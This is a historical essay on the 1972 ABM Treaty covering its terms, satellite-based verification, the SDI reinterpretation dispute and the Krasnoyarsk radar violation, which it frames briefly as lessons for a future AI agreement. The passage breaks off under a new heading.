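# The ABM Treaty's compliance disputes, the 2002 US withdrawal, and what they show about an AI agreement

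## What the ABM Treaty banned and how compliance was checked

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October. It had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002. For much of that time the two governments argued about what it allowed. Anyone drafting an agreement on AI would face two of the same difficulties. Outsiders cannot easily tell what a computing facility is doing, and a party can later reinterpret the terms it signed.

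### Why two nuclear powers limited their own defences

The case for governments agreeing to leave their own people open to attack starts from deterrence. Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given as US Secretary of Defense, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He defined a first-strike capability as the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. Missile defences affect both, because a country that struck first would destroy many of its opponent's missiles on the ground, and its defence would then have to stop only the survivors. A defence that looked weak against a full attack could therefore look quite threatening to the side that expected to fire second, and that side's obvious response was to build more warheads.

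*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, had put figures on that answer. Both versions of the proposed American system, Nike-X, would have covered the whole country thinly with long-range interceptors. One version added short-range interceptors around 25 cities, and the other around 50. The table gives McNamara's estimates of American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

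| US defence | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviet Union had not responded to the defence | Deaths if it had added missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Lighter version, 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavier version, 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

In these estimates, the Soviet Union responded to the lighter version by adding 200 mobile missiles and to the heavier one by adding 650. McNamara thought it "most unrealistic" to assume no response. The cost of responding depended on how many American deaths Soviet planners believed they had to threaten. If 22 million was enough, they could offset the American defence by spending $0.25 for each American dollar. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. So offence was cheaper than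 defence over only part of the range, and McNamara's conclusion depended as much on Soviet determination as on cost.

The United States was already under the same pressure. The Soviet Union had begun to build a defence around Moscow, and McNamara recommended new missiles to get through it, including one that carried three separately aimed warheads. James Schlesinger, a later Secretary of Defense, recalled in 1985 that the government had considered expanding its arsenal to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads for this purpose.

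Soviet leaders did not accept the argument at first. In London in February 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin told British ministers that the American view amounted to "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). In the same conversation, he granted that defences on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other, and that ABM systems were very costly. President Lyndon Johnson pressed him for talks at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the greater cause of tension and that he wanted any talks to cover both offensive and defensive weapons, as Read, the State Department's executive secretary, recorded in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*.

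Meanwhile, in a September 1967 speech, McNamara warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and announced that the United States would deploy its own light missile defence, directed at China, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, attributes the decision to pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawks in Congress.

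Formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, opened in November 1969. The United States mainly wanted limits on defences, and the Soviet Union mainly wanted limits on offensive weapons. Nazarkin (2021), a Russian account of the talks, attributes this to Soviet progress in missile defence and the huge US lead in offensive forces. Soviet negotiators later proposed a treaty on defences alone, but the Americans refused because they hoped to trade their ABM programme for Soviet concessions on missiles. In May 1971 the two governments settled on a full treaty on defences and a more modest Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

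Nixon had not set out to get so strict a treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes an early plan for a limited system, Safeguard, that would protect American missile silos and stop small or accidental launches. By 1972 officials doubted that they could build much of it. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, argued for signing partly on the ground that Safeguard "would be limited in any case" and that an ABM race might not win political support at home. The Soviet reasons for signing are harder to document. Nazarkin writes that the American arguments eventually reached Soviet leaders, which fits what Kosygin had already conceded in London. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

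### How the articles fitted together

In Article I, the treaty's main promise, each party undertook not to deploy ABM systems for a defence of its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". In an analysis for the Senate, the State Department (1972) gave the construction of ABM radars as an example of providing a base, and included radars built for other purposes that could do ABM work. A country could therefore break Article I before building any extra interceptors.

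Article II defined an ABM system by its function of countering strategic ballistic missiles or their parts in flight. It listed the components "currently" in use as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and a long legal dispute over the word "currently" began in 1985. Components being built, tested, repaired or stored also counted, so a party could not keep a second system in reserve. The State Department noted that a party could also use an adjunct, a device that assists an ABM component without being able to replace it.

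Article III banned all deployment and then listed exceptions. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains that the centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart to stop a party from joining them into a regional defence. These exceptions reflected what the two countries already had. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States could finish the one it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to give up another it had started in Montana. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union maintained the Moscow system. The United States completed Grand Forks in 1975 and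 soon shut it down because its protection was not worth the running costs.

A hundred interceptors could do very little against a superpower. The two versions of Nike-X would have needed 2,300 and 8,500 interceptors. McNamara had projected that the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads by 1976, so even if each of 100 Soviet interceptors had destroyed one, nearly 99 per cent of the warheads would have got through.

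Article V barred the parties from developing, testing or deploying launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload within moments. With such launchers, a limit of 100 would have meant little. An agreed statement extended the ban to interceptors carrying more than one independently guided warhead. Article V also banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems and components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. Mobile components need little site preparation, so a country could manufacture them, store them and bring them out quickly. Space-based weapons would by their nature cover the whole country. The rules were looser for fixed land-based systems, which Article IV let each side develop and test at agreed ranges with no more than 15 launchers in all.

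The American delegation proposed that the word "mobile" should cover launchers and radars that were "not permanent fixed types", and on 13 April 1972 the Soviet delegation replied that the two sides had a common understanding. The exchange appears in the treaty's collection of side documents, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

Article VI barred both sides from giving air-defence missiles, or their launchers and radars, the ability to counter strategic missiles. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had been installing a missile network that American analysts called the Tallinn system, and McNamara reported that the intelligence agencies could not agree whether it was for use against bombers, ballistic missiles or both. Article VI also banned testing air-defence systems "in an ABM mode". A ban on tests is useful because the other side can observe a test,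 while it can only guess at what an untested missile might do. However, the treaty did not define "ABM mode". The American delegation gave examples in a unilateral statement in April 1972, among them firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. The two governments did not agree on a joint clarification until 1978.

### Why large radars were the slow part

American intelligence on the Tallinn system also shows why the negotiators spent so much effort on radars. Assuming the missile was good enough, analysts judged that Tallinn sites could defend areas large enough to matter strategically, but only if they received tracking data from the big Soviet radars known in the West as Hen House and Dog House.

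To stop a warhead, a defence has to detect it at long range, compute its path, tell it apart from decoys, track it precisely and steer an interceptor to meet it. Older radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects, so a large attack would overwhelm them. A large phased-array radar stands still and steers its beam electronically. McNamara wrote that such a beam could move a million times faster than a mechanical structure, which lets one radar follow many objects at once. The most capable type in the Nike-X plan could direct the whole engagement, a role called battle management. Radars would have taken $6.5 billion, or 73 per cent, of the $8.9 billion that the Defense Department would have invested in the lighter version of the plan.

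The large fixed installations that a nationwide defence needed took years to build, and nobody could hide them. Under McNamara's schedule, if the US government had decided in January 1967 to deploy Nike-X, the first parts would have started work in about four years and the complete system in seven or eight. The treaty's design was based on this delay. The negotiators were worried about breakout, in which one side leaves a treaty's limits faster than the other can respond. By restricting the large installations and banning the mobile components that could have replaced them, the treaty gave each side years of warning, in which it could add missiles or build a defence of its own.

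The negotiators could not ban all large radars, because both countries needed them to warn of an attack. Yet an early-warning radar has some of the same abilities as a battle-management radar. In 1970, the American delegation told the Soviet side that the Hen House radars had "a significant ABM potential". Article VI therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A radar there can detect approaching warheads but covers little of the airspace over the interior, where a defence would have to guide its interceptors. It is also easier to attack. Agreed Statement F placed related limits on other large phased-array radars, with exceptions that became important at Krasnoyarsk. Analysts can check where a radar is and which way it faces from satellite photographs, so neither side had to prove what a radar was for.

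### How each side checked the other

The treaty gave neither country a right to inspect the other's sites. Under Article XII, each side relied on its national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's, which according to the State Department would rule out tampering with a satellite in orbit. Each also promised not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them, but neither had to change the way it already built, assembled or repaired things. A government that had always done some work under a roof could keep doing it there.

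Satellites could count launchers and find new radars, but they were much worse at showing what a building was for. Article XIII therefore set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials confidentially discussed compliance and unclear terms. In the State Department's example, one party would raise a question about something its satellites had seen, and the other could provide information "on a voluntary basis" to clear it up. The commission could also consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals to amend the treaty. It had no judge or inspectors, and it could settle a question only if both governments agreed on the answer.

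This was enough for about a decade. The United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance in the treaty's early years, but most of the problems lay in grey areas, and the two sides resolved them by working out agreed statements (Podvig 2000, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*). A joint review in 1977 reaffirmed the treaty. But the United States had closed its only ABM site, and neither government was pressing hard against the limits, so the commission's early record is weak evidence of how it would handle a serious dispute.

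### The line between research and development

Article V forbids the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" mobile and space-based systems. No article mentions research, because satellites could not observe work inside a laboratory, and a ban that neither side could check would have created suspicion without adding much security.

That left the problem of where research ends. The American negotiators placed the line at the point where a prototype, or a rough working model of a component, leaves the laboratory and is ready for field testing. The treaty allowed research up to that point, but work beyond it counted as development, which was illegal for a space-based weapon. The negotiators chose this point because field tests take place outdoors, where the other side has some chance of observing them. A country could therefore make considerable progress on a banned weapon before the treaty applied.

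Soviet negotiators accepted this meaning by implication, but neither the treaty nor its agreed statements define "develop". Critics of the treaty later used this gap. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* described the field-testing line as the restrictive view of development and pointed to testimony that supported a looser one. The line was reasonable in 1972, when a space-based defence was a distant prospect, but it became harder to maintain once a government wanted to build one.

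### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the years that followed

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", studied lasers, particle beams and space-based interceptors, with the goal of defending the whole country. The research did not violate the treaty, but deploying such a defence would have violated Article I, and field-testing its space-based parts would have violated Article V as both governments had understood it. The United States spent about $20 billion on the programme through fiscal year 1990. By 1987 the planned first phase aimed to stop 40 per cent of a leading wave of 4,700 warheads, much less than Reagan had called for. Soviet leaders saw the programme as part of a coordinated American effort to change the strategic balance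 (Podvig 2013), and its reliance on space-based parts convinced them that they had been right to worry about American military work in space.

The main events from then until the end of the treaty were these:

- **March 1983:** Reagan announces the programme that becomes SDI.
- **Summer 1983:** The United States reports a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and soon calls it a violation.
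- **October 1985:** The Reagan administration announces the broad reading, under which both sides could develop and test systems based on new technology anywhere.
- **October 1986:** Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev fail to agree on SDI at their summit in Reykjavik.
- **Late 1987:** Congress limits SDI tests to those that comply with the traditional reading, which bans development and testing of all mobile and space-based ABM systems.
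- **September 1989:** The Soviet Union offers to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions.
- **July 1993:** President Bill Clinton's administration confirms the traditional reading.
- **November 1993:** The Standing Consultative Commission begins talks on how to separate ABM systems from defences against shorter-range missiles.
- **September 1997:** The United States and Russia sign agreements on that boundary.
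- **13 December 2001:** President George W. Bush gives Russia six months' notice of withdrawal.
- **13 June 2002:** The withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends.

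## The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American analysts found a huge unfinished radar in satellite photographs of central Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, but this one stood at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk and about 740 kilometres inside the Soviet border. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. The two governments argued for six years, until the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to pull the radar down.

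### A limit on size and an exception for purpose

Article VI, which contains the rule on early-warning radars, sets no size limit. Nitze and Timbie, in a *Briefing Memorandum* to Secretary of State George Shultz in September 1988, pointed out that it does not even mention phased arrays. The size limit is in Agreed Statement F, which covers phased-array radars of every kind and measures each one by its "potential":

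potential = average emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

Each side agreed not to deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million, apart from listed exceptions. That threshold matched the official size of an ABM radar, since *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* gives the same number, in Agreed Statement B, for the smaller of the two large ABM radars that each country could have at its silo-defence site.

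A radar as large as the one near Krasnoyarsk passes that threshold at very low power. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives the receiving antenna of this type as 80 by 80 metres, or 6,400 square metres. Dividing three million by that area gives a limit of about 470 watts. This type of radar transmits from a separate antenna of 30 by 40 metres, and Agreed Statement F does not explain which of the two to count. Counting the smaller one raises the limit to 2,500 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. A radar that looks for warheads thousands of kilometres away needs far more than that, whatever its purpose. Every radar of this class therefore exceeded the limit, and its legality depended on which exception, if any, applied to it.

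*National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan's August 1988 instructions to American negotiators (in the State Department's historical documents series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*), lists five exceptions under which a large phased-array radar was legal. Three covered radars inside a permitted ABM area, at an agreed test range, or on the country's periphery facing outward for early warning. The other two depended only on purpose, so a radar was legal anywhere if it was for tracking objects in outer space or for use as a national technical means of verification.

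Early warning and space tracking are hard to separate because a radar that can detect warheads above the atmosphere can also detect satellites. The treaty had no rule for radars that did both. Podvig writes that the first Soviet early-warning radars were adapted from a space-surveillance design, and that a 1972 Soviet plan called for the whole warning network to track objects in orbit as well.

### Why Moscow built it inland

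The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its warning network. It was meant to cover the north-east, from which missiles launched by American submarines in the Pacific would come. The treaty would have required a radar for that sector to be on the northern or eastern edge of Siberia.

In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the American arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes how the Soviet Union chose the radar's site, drawing on a 1995 book by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts. One legal site was near Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather would have made construction very difficult and there was no infrastructure to support it. The site near Krasnoyarsk was much easier to build on. After a long internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff, the military's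 central planning body, chose Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov write that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor" and that nobody at the time imagined the political trouble to come.

Former insiders have some reason to make a treaty violation look like a budget decision, but their explanation fits what others concluded at the time. An American arms control official told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that the Soviet Union could have built the radar on the periphery "at somewhat higher cost" (*Soviet Radar Site*). *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1987 editorial in the same newspaper, argued that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same work legally.

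The treaty made an exception for space-tracking radars. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the Krasnoyarsk radar as one for space surveillance. This was partly true, since the radar would certainly have tracked satellites. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, so Podvig concludes that it belonged in the early-warning category.

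Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty well before they admitted it. Vitaly Katayev (1986), an adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced into the country to cover the north-eastern missile threat. He also wrote that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about the control of space and disputed them.

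The Soviet Union took this risk for a fairly small military gain. The north-eastern gap was never closed, and Podvig argues that it mattered little. The only American missiles that could have exploited it were the Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific. They could not reliably destroy protected military targets such as missile silos, so they were unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike.

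### How American analysts identified it

Six months after the discovery, US intelligence photo interpreters reported their findings in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). In the first picture, antenna modules already filled about three-quarters of the transmitter's face, and cloud hid the receiver building. The interpreters compared the site with similar radars they had watched being built from the start, and estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years. They expected the outside to be complete by 1986.

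The radar structure was 86 metres high, and the Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long northern nights for the delay in spotting it. The delay cut into the years of notice on which the treaty relied, since about half of the visible construction period had passed before anyone in Washington knew. However, more time was left than those dates suggest, because fitting out such a radar is slow. Construction at Pechora began in 1975, and the radar there did not begin operating until the mid-1980s, five years behind schedule.

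The United States argued that none of the exceptions applied. The site was not in the Moscow ABM area or at the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan. It was not on the periphery either, since the interpreters measured 760 kilometres to the nearest border, to the south. The antennas faced north-east, where the border was 4,600 kilometres away across Soviet territory.

The radar's receiver was 95 metres long, and the interpreters expected it to reach the same height as those at Pechora, Lyaki and Sary Shagan. The transmitter matched the one at Sary Shagan. According to Directive 313, the Soviet side had described radars like these as early-warning radars.

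The tilt of the antennas also suggested that the radar was built for missile warning rather than for tracking satellites. A phased array works best straight ahead, so builders tilt it towards the part of the sky that matters most. The antennas at Abalakovo leaned back 20 degrees, like those of the other new warning radars and the older Hen House warning radars. This tilt let the Hen House radars follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. Unlike Abalakovo, a different version of Hen House, which the National Photographic Interpretation Center believed was mainly for tracking satellites, combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky.

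The radar's location also suited early warning, because its field of view covered eastern Siberia and filled the last large gap in Soviet warning coverage. The location was poor for tracking satellites. American officials argued that the radar could not observe Soviet spacecraft launched from existing ranges as they entered orbit or landed, and that it would see satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally. It could not follow the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. Other Soviet radars did all this work better.

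Soviet negotiators responded to the point about tilt by suggesting that the beam's "electrical axis" would differ from the direction the antenna faced. That is possible with a phased array, but it does not explain why anyone would build a space-tracking radar facing the horizon and then steer its beam away from the horizon. The arguments from design and tilt were the strongest part of the American case because they relied on features that satellites could measure. The claims about what the Soviet space programme needed were more open to dispute.

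The case against the radar persuaded even people with strong reasons to protect the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Robert McNamara both criticised the Soviet explanation in print. Paul Warnke, who had run arms control policy under President Jimmy Carter, testified to Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation.

### Early warning or battle management

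The radar's location violated Article VI even if it was built only for early warning. Building it to manage a missile defence would have been much more serious, because it would have suggested that the Soviet Union was preparing the nationwide defence that Article I banned. Public discussion often did not distinguish between the two. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the radar could serve as the "battle manager" for much of Soviet Asia, directing interceptors and assessing whether they had hit.

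The radar's frequency is evidence against a battle-management role. Podvig lists its wavelength as 1.5 to 2 metres, or 150 to 200 megahertz, and American estimates put the frequency near 150. Long waves suit long-range detection but locate a target less precisely. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 2-metre wave and an 80-metre antenna give 0.025 radians, or a beam about 25 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. For the battle-management radar that the Soviet Union was building legally near Moscow, Podvig lists a wavelength of about a centimetre and an antenna 16 metres across. Its beam would be about 600 metres wide at the same distance. Radars can fix a target's position more finely than the width of the beam, but a fortyfold difference is hard to make up when guiding an interceptor. Low frequencies are also more vulnerable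 to blackout, in which nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere disturb the air so much that radar signals cannot get through.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress and several of their staff tour the site, which was almost unheard of for a secret military installation. The buildings were empty shells, poorly built and years from operation. They had windows on most floors and no protection against blast or the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and the radar relied on power from outside. This design made it very unlikely that military planners expected the radar to direct a nuclear battle. Anthony Battista, a technical expert on the tour, judged that it would be an early-warning radar and "not a very good one, either".

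The Americans learned much less from the visit about whether the radar was legal, because nobody disputed where it stood or which way it faced. A year later Shultz told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the visit had confirmed what the United States already knew, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

US intelligence agencies had leaned from the beginning towards the view that the radar was for early warning. The National Photographic Interpretation Center gave that as its function in January 1984. Robert Gates, then a senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Congress that analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for battle management. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that Gates described them as fixed, "potentially quite vulnerable"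 installations and wrote that any defence relying on a few of them might not be worth having. The CIA later reportedly concluded that the radar was not well designed for missile defence.

Officials who suspected that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence thought it could contribute without guiding interceptors itself. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA specialist on strategic weapons, testified that it could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then direct the interceptors. He added that this did not prove an intention to build a nationwide defence. Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, went further and called such radars "the foundation for any system of territorial defense". Supporters of this view could point to the radar's location near important Soviet missile bases, which would be natural places to defend, and to the wider Soviet radar-building programme. *The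 Soviets and SDI* (1986) counted nine new large radars, three of them detected that year.

Gershwin was technically right that the radar's tracking data could have fed a defence, but so could data from the legal radars at Pechora and elsewhere. His point explained why the negotiators had worried about large radars in general, but did little to show that this one had a special purpose. By 1988 the official American position was more careful than Perle's. Directive 313 described the radar as "at least an early warning radar", with a potential to assess attacks in support of missile defence. The physical evidence points to early warning, and internal Soviet papers that have since come out support that reading.

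### The bargaining, offer by offer

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in the autumn of 1983. For two years the Soviet side said only that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Its position then changed in stages.

| Date | What Moscow offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | To stop construction | The United States would give up its new radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Britain |
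| October 1987 | A halt to construction, with immediate effect | Nothing |
| July 1988 | To dismantle the radar in a verifiable way | An American commitment to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years |
| September 1988 | To turn the site into an international centre for space research | Nothing |
| May 1989 (reported) | To dismantle the radar completely | American adherence to the traditional reading of the treaty |
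| September 1989 | To dismantle the radar completely | Nothing |

Washington rejected the first exchange because it regarded its own two radars as legal modernisations of older ones. It welcomed the 1987 halt but did not accept it as a remedy, since work could resume at any time.

A month after the halt, six senior Soviet officials, including Zaikov, Chebrikov and Shevardnadze, still recommended pressing for a deal that covered the American radars (*Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, 1987). As "a measure of last resort", they suggested offering to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, made a very similar offer in public, while still insisting that the radar was for tracking "space objects" (Los Angeles Times,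 *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The Soviet Union had thus reached its fallback position more than a year before the dispute ended. Its unconditional offer in 1989 went further than anything in the 1987 paper.

**The threat to declare a material breach.** That same summer, the Reagan administration considered a stronger legal charge. In the law of treaties, a material breach is a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end the treaty. The United States had already called the radar a "significant violation", but that label did not give it this right. On 28 June 1988, Senator Malcolm Wallop and nineteen other members of Congress urged Reagan to declare a material breach, according to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

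Reagan's advisers disagreed at a White House meeting in July. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed a declaration, arguing that the United States had no banned project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defence fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took a harder line. They feared that Soviet crews could equip the existing buildings quickly, and they did not want Moscow to benefit from breaking the rules (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

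Internal records show that the United States had little to back up its threat. According to the *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, one participant told Reagan that nobody was advising him to abandon the treaty and that "we are kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning that the Pentagon had no weapons project ready to serve as retaliation. Officials warned in a 1988 memorandum that reporters would ask what had prompted the United States to declare a breach when intelligence showed that nothing at the site had changed. According to another assessment, declaring a breach and then doing nothing might make the United States look weak and make it harder to act later.

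Reagan compromised. On 8 August the White House announced that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach and that the Defense Department would prepare "appropriate and proportionate responses" (Reagan Library, 1988), but it put off the decision until after the treaty's next review.

The treaty required the two parties to review it together every five years, and the third review opened in Geneva on 24 August 1988. Directive 313 left the American delegation almost no room to negotiate. The delegation was to keep the meeting to a week, avoid technical discussion and refuse any joint statement unless the Soviet side agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to demolish both main buildings and blow up their foundations, not just remove the equipment.

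The Soviet delegation would not agree without conditions, and the conference ended on 31 August with no joint statement. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) repeated the warning about a material breach. It also threatened that the United States would conclude no new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. That included START, the treaty then under negotiation to reduce long-range nuclear forces.

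In September Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into a space centre for international science. Shevardnadze defended the idea to Shultz with some feeling, asking why anyone should destroy a costly building that scientists could use. He offered to let experts from several countries decide which parts broke the treaty and remove them. The Soviets were also still offering to dismantle the radar if the United States promised not to withdraw from the treaty.

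Shultz replied that "the existence of the radar was the problem", in the words of the American note-taker. A space centre could become a warning radar again, and the rule was meant to keep either side from having such a building ready in advance. He saw no difficulty if the Soviet Union took the radar down and put something else on the site.

After that meeting Nitze and Timbie turned the objection into two tests. The remedy had to end any early-warning capability at Krasnoyarsk, and it had to restore the construction time that the negotiators had counted on in 1972. Both antennas and the buildings housing them would have to be removed, though the power supply and some support buildings might stay. One of Karpov's suggestions was to replace the transmitting array with a dish antenna, but Nitze and Timbie noted that some dish radars could also give early warning, so this might fail the first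 test.

Burns, the head of the American delegation in Geneva, and Karpov discussed the same points again at breakfast in New York on 27 September, without result. In December Gorbachev said that the radar was "being dismantled". President-elect George H. W. Bush asked whether this was new, and Reagan's aides told him it was not. On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the charge to a material breach (*Editorial Note*, Foreign Relations of the United States).

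**Wyoming and after.** The new administration kept the same demand and turned down another conditional offer in May. In September 1989 Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming and agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. Krepon writes that Shevardnadze also told Baker it was an early-warning radar, which the Soviet Union had put there for convenience and to save money. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had been an open violation of the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Katayev's note shows that at least one well-placed official had the answer by the end of 1986, and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper on how to bargain over the radar.

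Demolition was slow to begin. In February 1990 the Bush administration said that work had not started, although a large crane had reportedly arrived. By October the Soviet newspaper Rabochaya Tribuna was describing the radar's "sad fate" under the headline "Hitting a Secret Installation With a Sledgehammer", and in January 1991 it printed readers' ideas for other uses of the site (*Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested*).

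### Why Moscow gave way

American persistence mattered. Two administrations made the same demand for six years and refused every trade. If Washington had accepted the 1985 exchange, the unfinished radar would have stayed where it was and the United States would have lost two of its own. Linking the demand to START gave Washington leverage because Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and Krepon treats this as the main reason Gorbachev accepted demolition. It also helped that Democrats and Republicans agreed the radar was illegal, since Moscow could not expect better terms from the next president.

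Persistence explains the timing less well. The same American demand had produced no offer before Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and the first offer came seven months later. The threat to declare a material breach may have hurried Karpov's proposal in July 1988. The Los Angeles Times thought so, but it mistakenly believed that Reagan's advisers had recommended a declaration, when they were split. Soviet officials had also drafted the substance of that proposal the previous November. The final concession came eight months after Reagan had left office without carrying out the threat.

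By then the Soviet view of SDI had changed. From 1985 the radar had been useful to Moscow as something to trade for limits on American missile defence. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses Soviet archives to show that the need for those limits weakened. In 1987 the Soviet leadership approved a programme of countermeasures, such as missiles with a shorter boost phase and better decoys, which were relatively cheap and mostly used proven technology. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their nuclear forces without first stopping SDI.

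Soviet negotiators nevertheless kept asking for promises about the ABM Treaty until May 1989, so the change took time to affect the talks. At the Wyoming meeting they stopped asking for anything in return for the radar and no longer required limits on missile defence before signing START (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*). Dropping both conditions together suggests that the radar had lost its value as a bargaining chip and had become only an obstacle to a treaty Gorbachev wanted. At home, Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof that the new foreign policy corrected mistakes rather than hiding them. American firmness probably explains why Moscow got nothing for the radar, but Gorbachev's priorities better explain why it gave way in 1989.

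The settlement left the space-tracking exception as it was. In September 1988 the American delegation in Geneva had argued for agreeing on criteria for distinguishing types of radar. It wrote that the lack of such criteria in 1972 had given Moscow its cover story, and that leaving the gap open would invite the same problem again (Hammer, in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). In Directive 313, issued a month earlier, Washington had told negotiators not to raise an exchange of radar characteristics, on the ground that features visible to satellites could not clearly separate ABM radars from early-warning radars. Yet the American case on Krasnoyarsk had depended on such features to distinguish an early-warning radar from a satellite-tracking radar.

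## Other disputed radars, tests and lasers

Most disputes over the ABM Treaty were smaller than the one over Krasnoyarsk, and the two governments settled several of them in private. The outcome usually depended on how much the accused side would lose by changing what it was doing. A side could switch off a radar during a missile test with little loss, but giving up a large radar station meant losing years of work and leaving a gap in its early-warning coverage.

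### Inside the Standing Consultative Commission

The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, and Robert Buchheim, who held the post in 1979, described its work to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at a closed hearing that September. The declassified record is *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). When American intelligence saw something doubtful, officials from several agencies reviewed the evidence and the president decided whether to raise it. The United States first raised such a concern at a special session in early 1975, and Graybeal listed eight questions it had raised. Some did not concern missile defence, because the commission also handled the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

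The commission's rules kept its proceedings secret unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal said secrecy let officials clear up a doubtful activity before outsiders concluded that it was a violation. Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but resented hearing it "out in the street".

### An air-defence radar and the meaning of "ABM mode"

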